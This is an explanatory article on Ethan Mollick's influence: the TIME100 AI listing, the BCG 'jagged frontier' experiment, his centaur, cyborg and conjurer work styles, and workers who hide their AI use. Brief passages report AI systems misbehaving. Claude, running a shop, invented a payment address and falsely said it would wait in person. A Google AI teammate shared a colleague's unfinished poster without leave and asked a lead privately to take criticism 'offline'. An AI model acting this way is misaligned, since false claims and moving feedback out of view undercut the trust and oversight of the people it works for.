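# Ethan Mollick's influence on how people understand and use AI: his terms and his place on the TIME100 AI list

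## Who Ethan Mollick is and why TIME listed him

Ethan Mollick is an American professor of management at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. His field is entrepreneurship and innovation, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 he has written mostly about how people can use artificial intelligence. He co-directs Wharton's Generative AI Labs with Lilach Mollick. He writes the newsletter One Useful Thing and has written two bestselling books, *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024) and *Co-Existence* (October 2026). In September 2024 TIME magazine put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He coined or popularized several phrases that managers and journalists now use to describe AI, such as "jagged frontier", his name for the uneven line between what AI does well and badly.

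Mollick studied start-ups before he turned to AI. According to Byrne's *MBA Professor Of The Year* (2024), he grew up in Wisconsin, graduated from Harvard in 1997, worked briefly in consulting and then founded a New York software company, eMeta, with a roommate. Mollick says they invented the newspaper paywall and that he still feels guilty about it. He then earned an MBA and a doctorate at MIT. The research listed in his Wharton faculty profile, *Ethan Mollick*, includes work on crowdfunded companies and on solo founders, who did no worse than teams. For another paper, he and a colleague used data from 27,082 players of a fundraising simulation. He had been building teaching games for years before chatbots arrived, which helps explain why so much of his AI work consists of exercises people can try themselves.

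### The TIME100 AI entry

TIME (2024) listed Mollick under "Thinkers", one of the list's four categories, alongside Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left that company in the spring. Most people in the category had built AI systems or worked on their dangers. TIME's *Ethan Mollick* (2024) instead credits him with concentrating on how people can use the tools now, while others speculate about the future of AI. The entry cites his bestselling book and his newsletter's 175,000 subscribers as signs of his reach. TIME did not mention the experiment with management consultants that made "jagged frontier" known among researchers.

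The rest of the entry is an interview, in which Mollick's most concrete advice is a rule of thumb that a person needs about ten hours with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time, to get a feel for it. He reasons that AI is unexpectedly good at some things and bad at others, that no one can say in advance which, and that the instruction manual everybody is waiting for will not come. He therefore advises people to use it for tasks they already do, where they know enough to judge the result. He offered no study to support the ten-hour figure. His comments to a Boston public radio station in July 2025 give some indirect support for learning through practice instead of following set prompting techniques. In WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* he said that his lab had tested many popular prompting tricks, such as being polite or telling the model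 to think out loud, and that they no longer made much difference.

To compile the list, TIME's editors and reporters asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for nominations, according to the magazine's press release (TIME, 2024). Sam Jacobs, the editor-in-chief, wrote that the staff also consulted members of the previous year's list and looked for "the best new additions" (TIME, 2024). Ninety-one of the hundred names were new. Neither account defines influence or describes a scoring formula.

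That makes the listing decent evidence that in mid-2024 the reporters who covered AI, and the insiders they talk to, thought Mollick mattered. It can't show that anyone worked or taught differently because of him, or that he mattered more than some other explainer whom TIME left out. With that much turnover, a single appearance is also little evidence of how long influence lasts. TIME was also close to its subject. It had published an essay by Mollick five months earlier, Jacobs noted that media companies "like TIME" were entering partnerships with AI companies, and the consulting firm Cognizant sponsored a dinner for people on the list. None of this suggests that anybody bought a place, but the listing should be weighed as a magazine's judgment.

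Others have since cited the listing as a credential. WBUR host Meghna Chakrabarti opened her interview with it, but changed "most influential" to "most important". Wharton attributes the honor to his work being "widely applied", a stronger claim than TIME made.

### Readers, reporters, teachers and officials

The best figures for Mollick's reach concern his readers. The count of 175,000 newsletter subscribers dates from September 2024, and the newsletter's public archive shows reactions but no subscriber total. The twelve posts he published between March 12 and October 20, 2026 drew between 787 and 2,218 likes each. A June post about a new model from the AI company Anthropic drew the most. Only some readers click "like", so these counts give only a minimum for his readership. *Co-Existence* came out on October 20, 2026, and by November 9 Mollick (2026) had thanked readers in *Fable 5.2 and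 Jagged AGI* for the book's two straight weeks on the New York Times bestseller list.

Reporters use him in two ways. One is as a tester of new models. On June 9, 2026 he described giving Anthropic's new Claude Fable a single prompt for a researched map of travel times. The same day Toohey (2026), in *Working with Anthropic's new model feels like being a patron*, retold the test for the blog Boing Boing: the model had set cheaper models to work gathering 2,200 flights and rail schedules, then wrote the code and checked it. In November the pattern repeated in Chinese. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), whose headline says roughly that a Wharton professor said "polish" and Claude wrote itself 87,000 words of rules, recounts how he had Fable 5.2 lead a crowd of AI agents in building 3D worlds. They made 328 in two days, of mixed quality. He told them to stop building and polish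 what they had, and later found that they had set up an internal bureaucracy to do it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews every major model himself, put Mollick's verdict that the model was "almost" AGI near the top of his own review, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a much-disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

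An unusual range of people, including reporters, also turn to him as an expert on work. Microsoft, which sells AI, introduces him as a leading thinker on disruptive technology in its podcast *What AI’s impact on individuals means for the health workforce and industry*. *What is Really Going on With AI and Jobs?*, from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of the tech industry, uses a conversation with him to argue that the job market is not collapsing but that AI could change how people enter careers. Part of his appeal may be that few others cover this subject. When Mills (2026) asked him which story journalists were missing, in the Axios interview *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he named what happens inside companies and said he was shocked at how rarely workers and managers appear in the coverage.

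His published material for teachers is mostly prompts, instructions that an instructor or student pastes into a chatbot to give it a role. *Assigning AI*, which he wrote with Lilach Mollick, describes seven roles, including tutor, coach and a simulated student for the real student to teach. A later paper by the pair adds "blueprints", prompts that help instructors write their own prompts. With four other co-authors, they described PitchQuest, a prototype in which AI agents play the mentor, investor and evaluator while a student practices pitching a company. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* (2024) links to a free library of the prompts. In early 2023, he told students in his syllabus that he expected them to use ChatGPT, that they were responsible for any errors it made, and that they had to say how they had used it. Wharton now lists a course called Vibefounding, in which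 MBA students build start-ups with AI tools.

It is harder to establish who else uses this material. The *Blogs* page of AI in Entrepreneurship Education, on a site hosted by Soka University of America, recommends the newsletter. This shows that an instructor reads him, but not that a university has adopted his prompts or his policy. The paper abstracts that Wharton reproduces describe the exercises as a starting point and mention a need for rigorous testing.

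On WBUR, Chakrabarti raised a real objection to Mollick's advice for schools: people drift toward whatever takes least effort, so they will mostly use a tool that makes writing easy to avoid writing. Mollick conceded most of this, saying that students who let AI answer their questions learn nothing but believe they have learned. He also cited experiments, including one in a large Harvard physics class, in which students with a well-prompted AI tutor did better than students in an active classroom. Both points can be true, but they support different advice. The good results came from tutoring that somebody had designed, while his advice to TIME, roughly "invite AI to everything you do", includes no such design. He seems to feel this tension. By November 2026 he was telling Mills that AI was "damaging schools" even as it had the potential to be a universal tutor.

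His influence on policymakers is the least documented. Chakrabarti said on air that he had advised the White House and Fortune 500 companies, and later asked him about the time "when you were advising the White House". She named no date, office or document. Mollick did not correct her, and answered that he talks to all the AI labs and to the leaders she had mentioned. His faculty profile includes only the general statement that he "advises numerous organizations". The website for his new book, *Co-Existence* (Mollick, 2026), includes the claim that his research has shaped how policymakers think, but that is sales copy. At most, this evidence shows that officials have probably talked to him. It is unknown whether they did anything as a result.

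Mollick has called for clear regulatory guidelines from government, according to Penn Today's *Five questions for Ethan Mollick*, which summarizes an interview with Politico. On WBUR he compared AI to electricity, which governments regulate in use but not when someone first generates it. He wants experts who respond quickly to problems as they appear, because he doubts that anyone can write down all the risks in advance.

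### Everyday harms and catastrophic risk

The electricity comparison fits Mollick's wider view of what can go wrong with AI. In an essay for TIME on April 1, 2024, *We're Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse*, he agreed that it was important to discuss AI escaping human control. But he objected that if the only question is whether to build such AI, a few dozen executives and officials make all the decisions and everyone else can only wait. He argued that existing AI would change work whatever happened next. An early controlled study had found time savings of more than 30 percent, and the most exposed workers were educated, well-paid people who had never faced automation before. Managers would have to choose between using those gains to fire people and using them to do more. He warned that enough wrong choices, through layoffs, surveillance or schools that leave some students behind,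 would result in "many small catastrophes".

He has held to this since, though his emphasis has varied. According to Penn Today's summary, he called AI's "apocalyptic" capabilities overrated. On WBUR in 2025 he called existential risk, the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, "very real", and said he did not know whether those who fear it or those who dismiss it were right. In November 2026 he told Mills that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that it was "stealing all the attention" from perhaps a thousand other things. His main example was jobs, where he wants policy to favor AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them.

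People who put catastrophic risk first answer that extinction can't be undone. A society can reverse a bad layoff policy, or at least compensate people for it, but Mollick's preferred method of reacting quickly once a problem shows up fails if the problem kills everyone. The same argument supports a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it in May 2023, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mollick's admission that he doesn't know who is right arguably also helps those who put catastrophic risk first, since a modest chance of a very large loss can still deserve the most attention.

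They can also dispute that attention works the way he says. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made respondents more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the larger concern. That counts against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes the public worry less about others. Legislators and newsrooms may still fit Mollick's complaint better, because their time is limited. The findings also don't undermine his point about agency, since a school principal can decide this term how her teachers use a chatbot but can't do much about a rogue superintelligence.

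### Early access and independence

Mollick's reviews appear on or near the day a model launches because companies let him use it beforehand, which he discloses prominently. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) opens with the disclosure that he had early access to Fable. He writes that he tested it on everything except software security, which the model's guardrails blocked. His November review of Fable 5.2 also opens with his use of the model before launch. He said on WBUR that he takes no money from any AI lab. Introducing their conversation in *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol stressed that Mollick evaluates every new model independently and that no AI company funds him. Topol thought this put him in a "rarified group of experts".

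Nothing contradicts that, but it answers only part of the question. Early access is worth a good deal to someone who writes about new models, since it lets him publish while everybody else is still reading the announcement, and the company that grants it can stop granting it. A reviewer in that position has a reason to stay on good terms even if he never thinks about it. He has a stake of his own as well, in that his books and newsletter sell better if AI matters a great deal. (The Fable 5.2 review begins with a link to buy *Co-Existence*.)

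The way he tests matters more, I think most readers would find, than who pays him.

For the November review, Mollick asked Fable to make "the most impressive thing I can share with people when you launch". A prompt like that tests the model at its best and shows little about how it performs in everyday use. To his credit, he also reports failures, such as the story of the self-made bureaucracy. But few of his readers can check either kind of result. The Canadian education technologist Stephen Downes recommends the review, especially to AI sceptics, in his commentary *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He notes, however, that using Fable for more than a few minutes at a time is beyond his budget, so he could not repeat any of the tests. He found them convincing on the assumption that Mollick is honest, which he considers fair.

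## The jagged frontier: the experiment behind the term and its spread

Mollick wrote in *The Shape of AI* in December 2025 that he and his co-authors invented the term "jagged frontier" in 2023. It is the phrase most closely linked to him, but when an interviewer from the software company Sana Labs brought it up, he also said he didn't want to take all the credit.

Mollick explained the image in a September 2023 newsletter post, *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. He compared the limit of AI's abilities to a castle wall. AI can do the tasks inside the wall, and the farther a task is from the center, the harder it seems to a person. The wall juts far out in some places and folds back toward the center in others because AI doesn't struggle with the same things as people. Two tasks that seem equally hard can therefore be on opposite sides of it. Mollick's example was a sonnet and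 a poem of exactly 50 words. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote good sonnets but kept missing the word count because it processed text as tokens, chunks that often don't match whole words. The wall is also invisible, so a person can't tell from the task itself which side it is on.

The frontier is jagged because what makes a task hard for people often has little to do with what makes it hard for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. Mollick and his co-authors applied the idea to office work, where a single afternoon's project can include tasks on both sides of the frontier, with no sign of which are which.

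### The experiment with Boston Consulting Group

The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper with Mollick as third author. The study involved 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7 percent of the firm's consultants at their level. They all first did a practice task without AI so the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus short training in writing prompts. BCG collected the data, and three of the nine authors worked there.

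The researchers gave 385 of the consultants, about half, work that they expected GPT-4 to do well. These consultants had to develop a shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, which included proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The other 373 got a single problem that the researchers had designed to lie outside the frontier. They had to use a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer. The researchers needed several attempts to find a problem that consultants could solve but GPT-4 would get wrong when someone simply pasted in the materials.

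The working paper gives these results for each group:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | about 91% | about 93% |
| Quality of shoe work, against no AI | – | +38% | +42.5% |
| Time to reach the last shoe task, against no AI | – | 27.6% less | 22.5% less |
| Correct answers on the brand problem | 84.5% | about 70% | about 60% |
| Time spent on the brand problem, against no AI | – | 18% less | 30% less |

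With both AI groups combined, consultants using GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the shoe tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that human graders scored more than 40 percent higher. On the brand problem, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

The quality figure depends on who grades the work. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same shoe work, the gain was under 20 percent, partly because GPT-4 gave the consultants without AI higher marks than the human graders did. Using AI also had a drawback that the average score doesn't show, which is that people using it came up with ideas more like one another's.

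Training helped on the shoe tasks but seems to have hurt on the brand problem, where the trained group did worst. The difference between the two AI groups on that problem was only weakly significant, so it could be chance, but a real effect would make sense if the prompting lessons made people more willing to rely on the AI's answers. Consultants with AI also wrote recommendations that graders rated higher, even when the consultants had picked the wrong brand, so managers who judge an analysis by how well it reads could be misled.

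Mollick focused most on what he called skill leveling. Among consultants who used AI, those in the bottom half on the practice task improved by 43 percent over their earlier scores, compared with 17 percent for the top half. Some of that difference may come from regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, with or without AI. Other experiments had found the same pattern, so the leveling was probably real, but the 43 percent figure may overstate it.

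The study's bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the brand problem because GPT-4 failed it. That failure proves such problems exist in consulting, but can't show how common they are. Mollick stressed how hard it had been to find one, which if anything suggests that they were already uncommon among tasks of this type in spring 2023.

The researchers had not built the consultants' response into the experiment. Without AI, more than five in six solved the brand problem, so most of those who had GPT-4 could presumably have caught its mistake, but many did not. Mollick calls this "falling asleep at the wheel", a phrase he took from an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse choices than recruiters with a poorer one. The danger beyond the frontier is partly that the AI fails and partly that people have stopped checking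 its work because it does well elsewhere.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and a third type

Mollick's remedy in 2023 was to work in one of two ways that he and his co-authors had seen among consultants who got the brand problem right with AI. A centaur, named after the half-human, half-horse creature, divides the work cleanly between person and AI. Mollick says he works this way when he picks the statistical methods for an analysis himself and lets AI make the graphs. A cyborg mixes human and AI work within each task, for instance by starting a sentence and having AI finish it. He recommended this approach for writing. The chess champion Garry Kasparov had already used "centaur" for people who play chess together with a computer, and "cyborg" dates from 1960.

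Because the researchers looked for these patterns among people who had succeeded, they could not say how many others had worked the same way and failed. A December 2025 paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including Mollick, fills part of this gap. It sorted more than 200 BCG consultants by how they had used AI on a single business problem. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 60 percent were cyborgs and 14 percent were centaurs. Another 27 percent were a new type, "self-automators", who pasted everything into one or two prompts and accepted the output, 44 percent of them without changing a word.

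The centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. One asked the AI for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. The cyborgs argued with the AI and checked its work, but its replies could still leave them more convinced of a wrong answer. This complicates the 2023 advice, which presented both styles as ways to get the benefits of AI without its errors. The institute now recommends the centaur style where mistakes have serious consequences and the cyborg style for brainstorming and persuasion. However, the centaurs learned little about using AI, though they learned more about the business problem.

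Nobody assigned the consultants to a style, and those who already knew how to solve the problem may have had less reason to hand it to the AI. The results therefore don't show that working like a centaur makes people accurate.

### Predicting failures or naming them

A skeptic could say that the jagged frontier explains nothing, because a task counts as inside the frontier if the model succeeds at it and outside if the model fails. The claim that AI helps people with tasks inside the frontier would then be nearly true by definition, and no failure could count against it.

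I think this complaint is about half right, if it means that the metaphor can't be used to predict which tasks AI will do well. Those predictions require knowing how a model works. Models process tokens, which gave a reason to expect trouble with counting words or letters, and they did have that trouble for a long time. The Sana Labs interviewer remarked that AI was winning gold medals in mathematics olympiads well before OpenAI could announce that ChatGPT reliably counted the r's in "strawberry". Someone who knew only that the frontier was jagged could not have predicted which would come first.

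The term implies that a model's success at one task is poor evidence that it will succeed at another that seems similar to us. Such inferences usually work for people. For example, an accountant who can handle a company's tax return can be trusted to add up a restaurant bill. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that one skill often predicts similar ones in people but not in AI. She adds that a model may answer a question correctly and then stumble when someone rewords it in a way that a person would consider equivalent. If models had failed only on the tasks that people find hardest, the frontier would have been smooth and the term would have been inaccurate.

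The idea is therefore useful as a warning against extrapolating from one task to another, and it supports Mollick's advice to learn by trying AI on work one knows well. It is less useful to those who must decide in advance, such as a hospital choosing whether to let a model read referral letters. The hospital would need test results on referral letters, because an average score across many kinds of task could mislead it. Economists have formally modeled this problem, with users who care about reliability on their own task but see only a general measure of quality.

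Any description of the frontier also goes out of date. In 2023 Mollick listed basic math among the tasks that were hard for large language models. By December 2025 he was writing that they were "really good at math now", and in November 2026 researchers at Google could cite formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Someone who learned in 2023 that AI can't do math, and never checked again, would have misunderstood the term "jagged frontier".

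### How the phrase spread

The 2023 paper's influence is clearest in business schools. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, an undated entry in the school's series on management terms, defines the frontier as the "nonintuitive strengths and weaknesses of AI performance relative to human performance", and how these change over time. The entry draws on the BCG study but names only one of its co-authors, Kate Kellogg, who teaches at MIT, so a reader could learn the term there without hearing of Mollick. According to the entry, AI can improve performance by "as much as 40%", but the working paper reported that figure as an average.

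The study took two and a half years to reach a journal. *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, when GPT-4 was several generations old (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). Lu (2026) called it "one of the most influential pieces on AI and work in recent years" when announcing the issue to other management scholars in *March-April 2026 Issue of Organization Science*. Lu was promoting the issue, but the editors put the paper first, which suggests that they agreed. The paper has also reached people who study teaching, and the Center for Engaged Learning includes it in an annotated reading list.

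The word "jagged" also spread through Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. In July 2024 he posted about "jagged intelligence", which he presented as his own coinage, for models that can solve complex math problems but wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence" on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, he guessed that the term might be Karpathy's. The 2023 paper came out ten months before Karpathy's post, but he could easily have chosen the word independently, since "jagged" is an ordinary word for an uneven edge.

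The two phrases also differ in emphasis. Karpathy's describes a property of the model, while the BCG paper is about people deciding what work to hand over to AI. The frontier matters in the paper because of what happens when they misjudge it.

Many writers now conflate the two. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, traces the word to the study that Mollick co-authored and adds that Karpathy popularized it. Her *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* illustrates it with a small shop that Anthropic set up for its Claude model to run. Claude invented a payment address, so it could not collect the money, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It later told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written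 by a large group of experts for governments, also described AI capabilities as "jagged". This shows that the word has entered policy writing, but it is weak evidence of Mollick's own influence, because by 2026 an author could have picked up the word from many other sources.

### From unreliable answers to questions of taste

Mollick has since changed what he means by jaggedness, but he still meant roughly what he had in 2023 when he applied the adjective to artificial general intelligence in April 2025. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Mollick wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted.

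In his notes on Mollick's December essay, *The Shape of AI*, the finance professor Mihail Velikov summarizes its argument that a single weak spot can hold back a whole job, so fixing it makes a lot of work possible at once. This happened when Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, became good enough to make slide decks. Velikov's version of the advice is to watch bottlenecks instead of benchmarks. Memory and learning on the job had hardly improved, and Mollick thought such gaps might keep AI from ever covering everything people do. The bottleneck argument is more useful than the original image of a jagged frontier because it gives a reason to care about some gaps more than others.

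In his November 9, 2026 essay on Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick goes further and calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He still calls Fable Jagged AGI, but says that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

His best example is a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading and long poems to memorize. Mollick asked Fable to create a fun version. It built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick and the other AI models he used to check it found no major errors. But the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which he called "accurate and joyless". When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game with bells to ring. Fable's explanations of the rhythm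 and wording of poems were also confident but did not account for what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and Fable then fixed it within minutes.

Mollick wonders whether this was a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted, and admits that it is sometimes hard to tell. His doubt matters for the concept because a gap in taste depends on who is judging, here one professor, while anyone could count the words in a 50-word poem. It is also unclear whether Fable could run a business that he asked it to set up. The plan, a service telling equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether it would work because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return.

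The label "jagged" is also very broad, because someone can apply it as long as AI does anything worse than people do. It fitted both o3 in April 2025 and Fable a year and a half later, although by Mollick's own account the kind of failure had changed completely.

AI models also still make simple errors. Two weeks after Mollick's essay, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper presenting a test of 544 questions that most people would find easy. They credit the "Jagged Frontier" to both the BCG paper and Karpathy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. But the questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to be consistently right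 across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. Given several tries, the same models could solve every family, so they lacked consistency more than ability.

Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, and that giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. This fits Moravec's observation that perception is harder for computers than reasoning.

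This test shares a weakness with the BCG brand problem. The authors started from embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media, and used a new question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once. They also wanted failures with "shock value". The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions published the same month, offers some independent support. Its designers argue that such a test should establish what people can solve separately from how models perform, and they also found that models were consistently weak on tasks that are easy for people.

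Mollick and the Google team can both be right because they tested models in different ways. He gave one model a handful of long projects and corrected it as he went, while they asked many models short questions repeatedly. At 97 percent accuracy, someone who asks a dozen questions will probably see no mistakes. At the same rate, a model checking 10,000 photographs of damaged parcels for a company would get about 300 wrong. Ordinary photographs may well be easier, though, than questions chosen because a model had once failed them.

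## Co-intelligence and secret cyborgs: working with AI and hiding it

Mollick uses "co-intelligence" to mean working with a chatbot as a partner, with the person directing and checking the work. It is also the title of his 2024 book. The American writer Tom Atlee was already using the word in the 1990s, when he founded the Co-Intelligence Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ways for groups and communities to think well together.

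### The four rules

Most of the book's practical advice follows from four rules. Mollick's first is to invite AI to the table, which means trying it on everything you do to find where the jagged frontier lies in your own job. His example, in a webinar that Knowledge at Wharton reported, was a founder who can't afford to hire help and has AI review a contract or write a press release. He thinks founders often get stuck on one or two things they can't do. But a founder who can't afford a lawyer usually can't tell whether the AI has understood the contract.

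The second rule, to be the human in the loop, deals with part of that problem. A language model produces likely words without a reliable way to verify them, so a person has to check whether they are true. Mollick also argues that people who stay involved keep their skills. Someone who edits a first draft written by AI, for example, tends to go along with its ideas instead of thinking the subject through. In *AI & Relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post, a reader of the book also worries that people who rely on AI will stop consulting other people. Mollick recommends AI as an "alien" perspective that can correct our biases, but the blogger doubts that a system trained on human writing is very alien.

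Mollick's third rule is to treat AI like a person and tell it what kind of person it is. Models often respond as people would, so a user can steer them by assigning a role or choosing a tone. The Wall Street Journal's *Learning to Live With AI* (2024) retells one of his examples. When he argued with a chatbot about whether it could have emotions, it called his view arrogant and ended the conversation. It told him it was sentient when he raised the subject in a friendly way. The replies show how much his manner affected the answers, but neither is evidence about what the chatbot felt.

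The last rule is to assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use. Habits and plans that depend on a model's current limits will soon be out of date. GPT-4 was the best model in the world while Mollick was writing the book. In October 2026, Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, counted 180 models that were better than GPT-4 had been at its release, 19 of which could run on a phone. (He had an AI do the research, and it also corrected his count of the months since the book.)

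The Wall Street Journal's reviewer called the rules "smart and well-informed" and suggested that readers start with them and go back to the background chapters as needed. The entrepreneur Derek Sivers, in *Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick*, gave the book two out of ten because he already knew nearly everything in it. Both verdicts make sense for a book aimed at people who had barely used AI.

In *Book Review*, published in the Journal on Baltic Security, Armstrong (2025) praises the book's clarity but raises a more serious objection, setting concerns about safety, equity, sustainability and risk against Mollick's "overarching optimism". The journal's readers have particular reason to care about risk, because trying AI on everything is more dangerous for an intelligence analyst whose bad draft could reach a minister than for a marketer who can throw one away.

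### Why Mollick declared the end of co-intelligence

Mollick wrote in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, published on One Useful Thing on June 4, 2026, that his first book was not out of date "exactly", but that it described a world of chatbots, in which people prompted, read the reply, added their own knowledge and prompted again. AI companies had always wanted systems that could work on their own, and in late 2025 they released what he considered the first real coding agents. He cited a study in which agents led to seventeen times more code, and a report from Anthropic that each of its developers was shipping eight times as much. A commenter objected that the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity because much of it may be bloat.

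A better measure for his argument is how long a task AI can finish, which the evaluation group METR estimated in human working time for tasks a model had at least a 50 percent chance of completing. By Mollick's account, this length rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, after which METR said its methods could no longer measure it accurately. A person can follow every step of a four-minute task, but doing so for a 17-hour task would use up most of the time saved.

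*Co-Existence* adds a third way of working to the centaur and the cyborg: the conjurer, who summons agents, assigns them work and evaluates the results. Mollick calls this the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that people lose control over how the AI gets its results. Evaluating the results distinguishes conjurers from the "self-automators" among the BCG consultants, who mostly accepted what the AI gave them.

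Mollick retains the idea of the jagged frontier and uses it to explain why people are still needed. In his publisher's summary (Penguin, 2026), AI that was better than people at everything would replace them, and AI that was worse at everything would hardly matter. Most jobs include tasks that AI does better and tasks that it does worse, so people have to handle the mixture. This argument depends on the gaps in AI's abilities lasting, and Mollick says only that small gaps create large needs for humans "at least for now".

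Judging by his writing in 2026, only the fourth of his rules is unchanged. In *Choosing to Stay Human*, Mollick (2026) adds a condition to the first, telling people to choose when and how they use AI. He drafted every chapter of the new book himself because he thought readers wanted his views in his own voice, and because he finds AI's long prose dull. He used AI models for feedback and fact-checking, and had Claude build the book's website, which took minutes.

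The second rule, about being the human in the loop, has changed the most. In November 2025 Mollick wrote that this person's role was shifting from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work. By October 2026 he was pointing out that a person "can only be in so many loops at once".

Mollick still finds it useful to think of AI as something like a person, but he has become more aware of where this fails. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, he describes a study in which Google researchers put an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months (Mollick, 2026). It did a lot of useful work, but it also posted a link to an unfinished poster whose owner didn't want anyone to see it yet. After an engineering lead publicly ordered it to be quiet, the AI asked the lead in a private message to take such feedback "offline". One person who saw the message concluded that the AI had feelings, and another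 said they had never wanted it to act human.

People outside Mollick's circle are already using the new scheme. Arnold (2026), in *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*, sorted 17 of her tasks as an educator into the three types. She insists on reading her qualitative research data herself, but has AI turn the week's circulars into a short audio briefing. Cyborg work was the hardest to describe, because after enough rounds of drafting and correcting she could not say which parts were hers. She expects students to have the same difficulty when they must declare how they used AI, which suggests that even people who want to be open about their use may not be able to describe it accurately.

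### Why workers hide it

Many workers don't want to be open about using AI. Mollick calls them secret cyborgs, and here "cyborg" means anyone who works with AI, however they use it. He was using the phrase by March 2023, in the One Useful Thing post *Secret Cyborgs*. Two early experiments had just found large gains from AI. In one, professionals wrote memos and similar documents 37 percent faster with ChatGPT. Mollick reasoned that people who got such gains would often keep quiet, because an AI-written letter is worth less once the recipient knows AI wrote it. He gave the full argument in One Useful Thing that June, and Fortune reported it the same day.

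Mollick argues that workers have incentives to hide their use of AI. A worker who reveals that it saves her time may be admitting that she broke a ban on ChatGPT, may lose the respect her work had earned, and may be showing the company how to do without her or her colleagues. By 2025 Mollick had added that she may get no reward, or simply more work. *Wharton professor says employees are hiding A.I. use* (Mollman, 2023) gives an example of a boss demanding more work. In a leaked video, the head of a marketing firm told staff that AI could do a content writer's eight-hour day in about 30 minutes, and that they should therefore produce 30 to 50 times as much, although his own figure would justify only about 16 times as much.

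Suppose an analyst uses AI to cut a weekly report from three hours to 20 minutes, a saving that Harvard Business Review's *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage* (2026) uses as an illustration. Over 48 working weeks she saves 128 hours, worth $6,400 if she values her time at $50 an hour. If she tells her manager, he fills those hours with other work. She also thinks telling him carries a 5 percent chance that she will eventually lose her job, which would cost her $30,000, so her expected loss rises by $1,500. She would need a reward worth at least $7,900 to be no worse off for telling him, so thanks at a team meeting would not be enough.

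If 20 colleagues who write similar reports all copied her method, the firm would gain 2,560 hours a year, worth $128,000. That is far more than the $7,900 it could pay her, but the firm doesn't know about her method. Even a bonus may not be enough to persuade her to share it, because the hours saved add up to more than one full-time job, and a colleague could lose theirs as a result.

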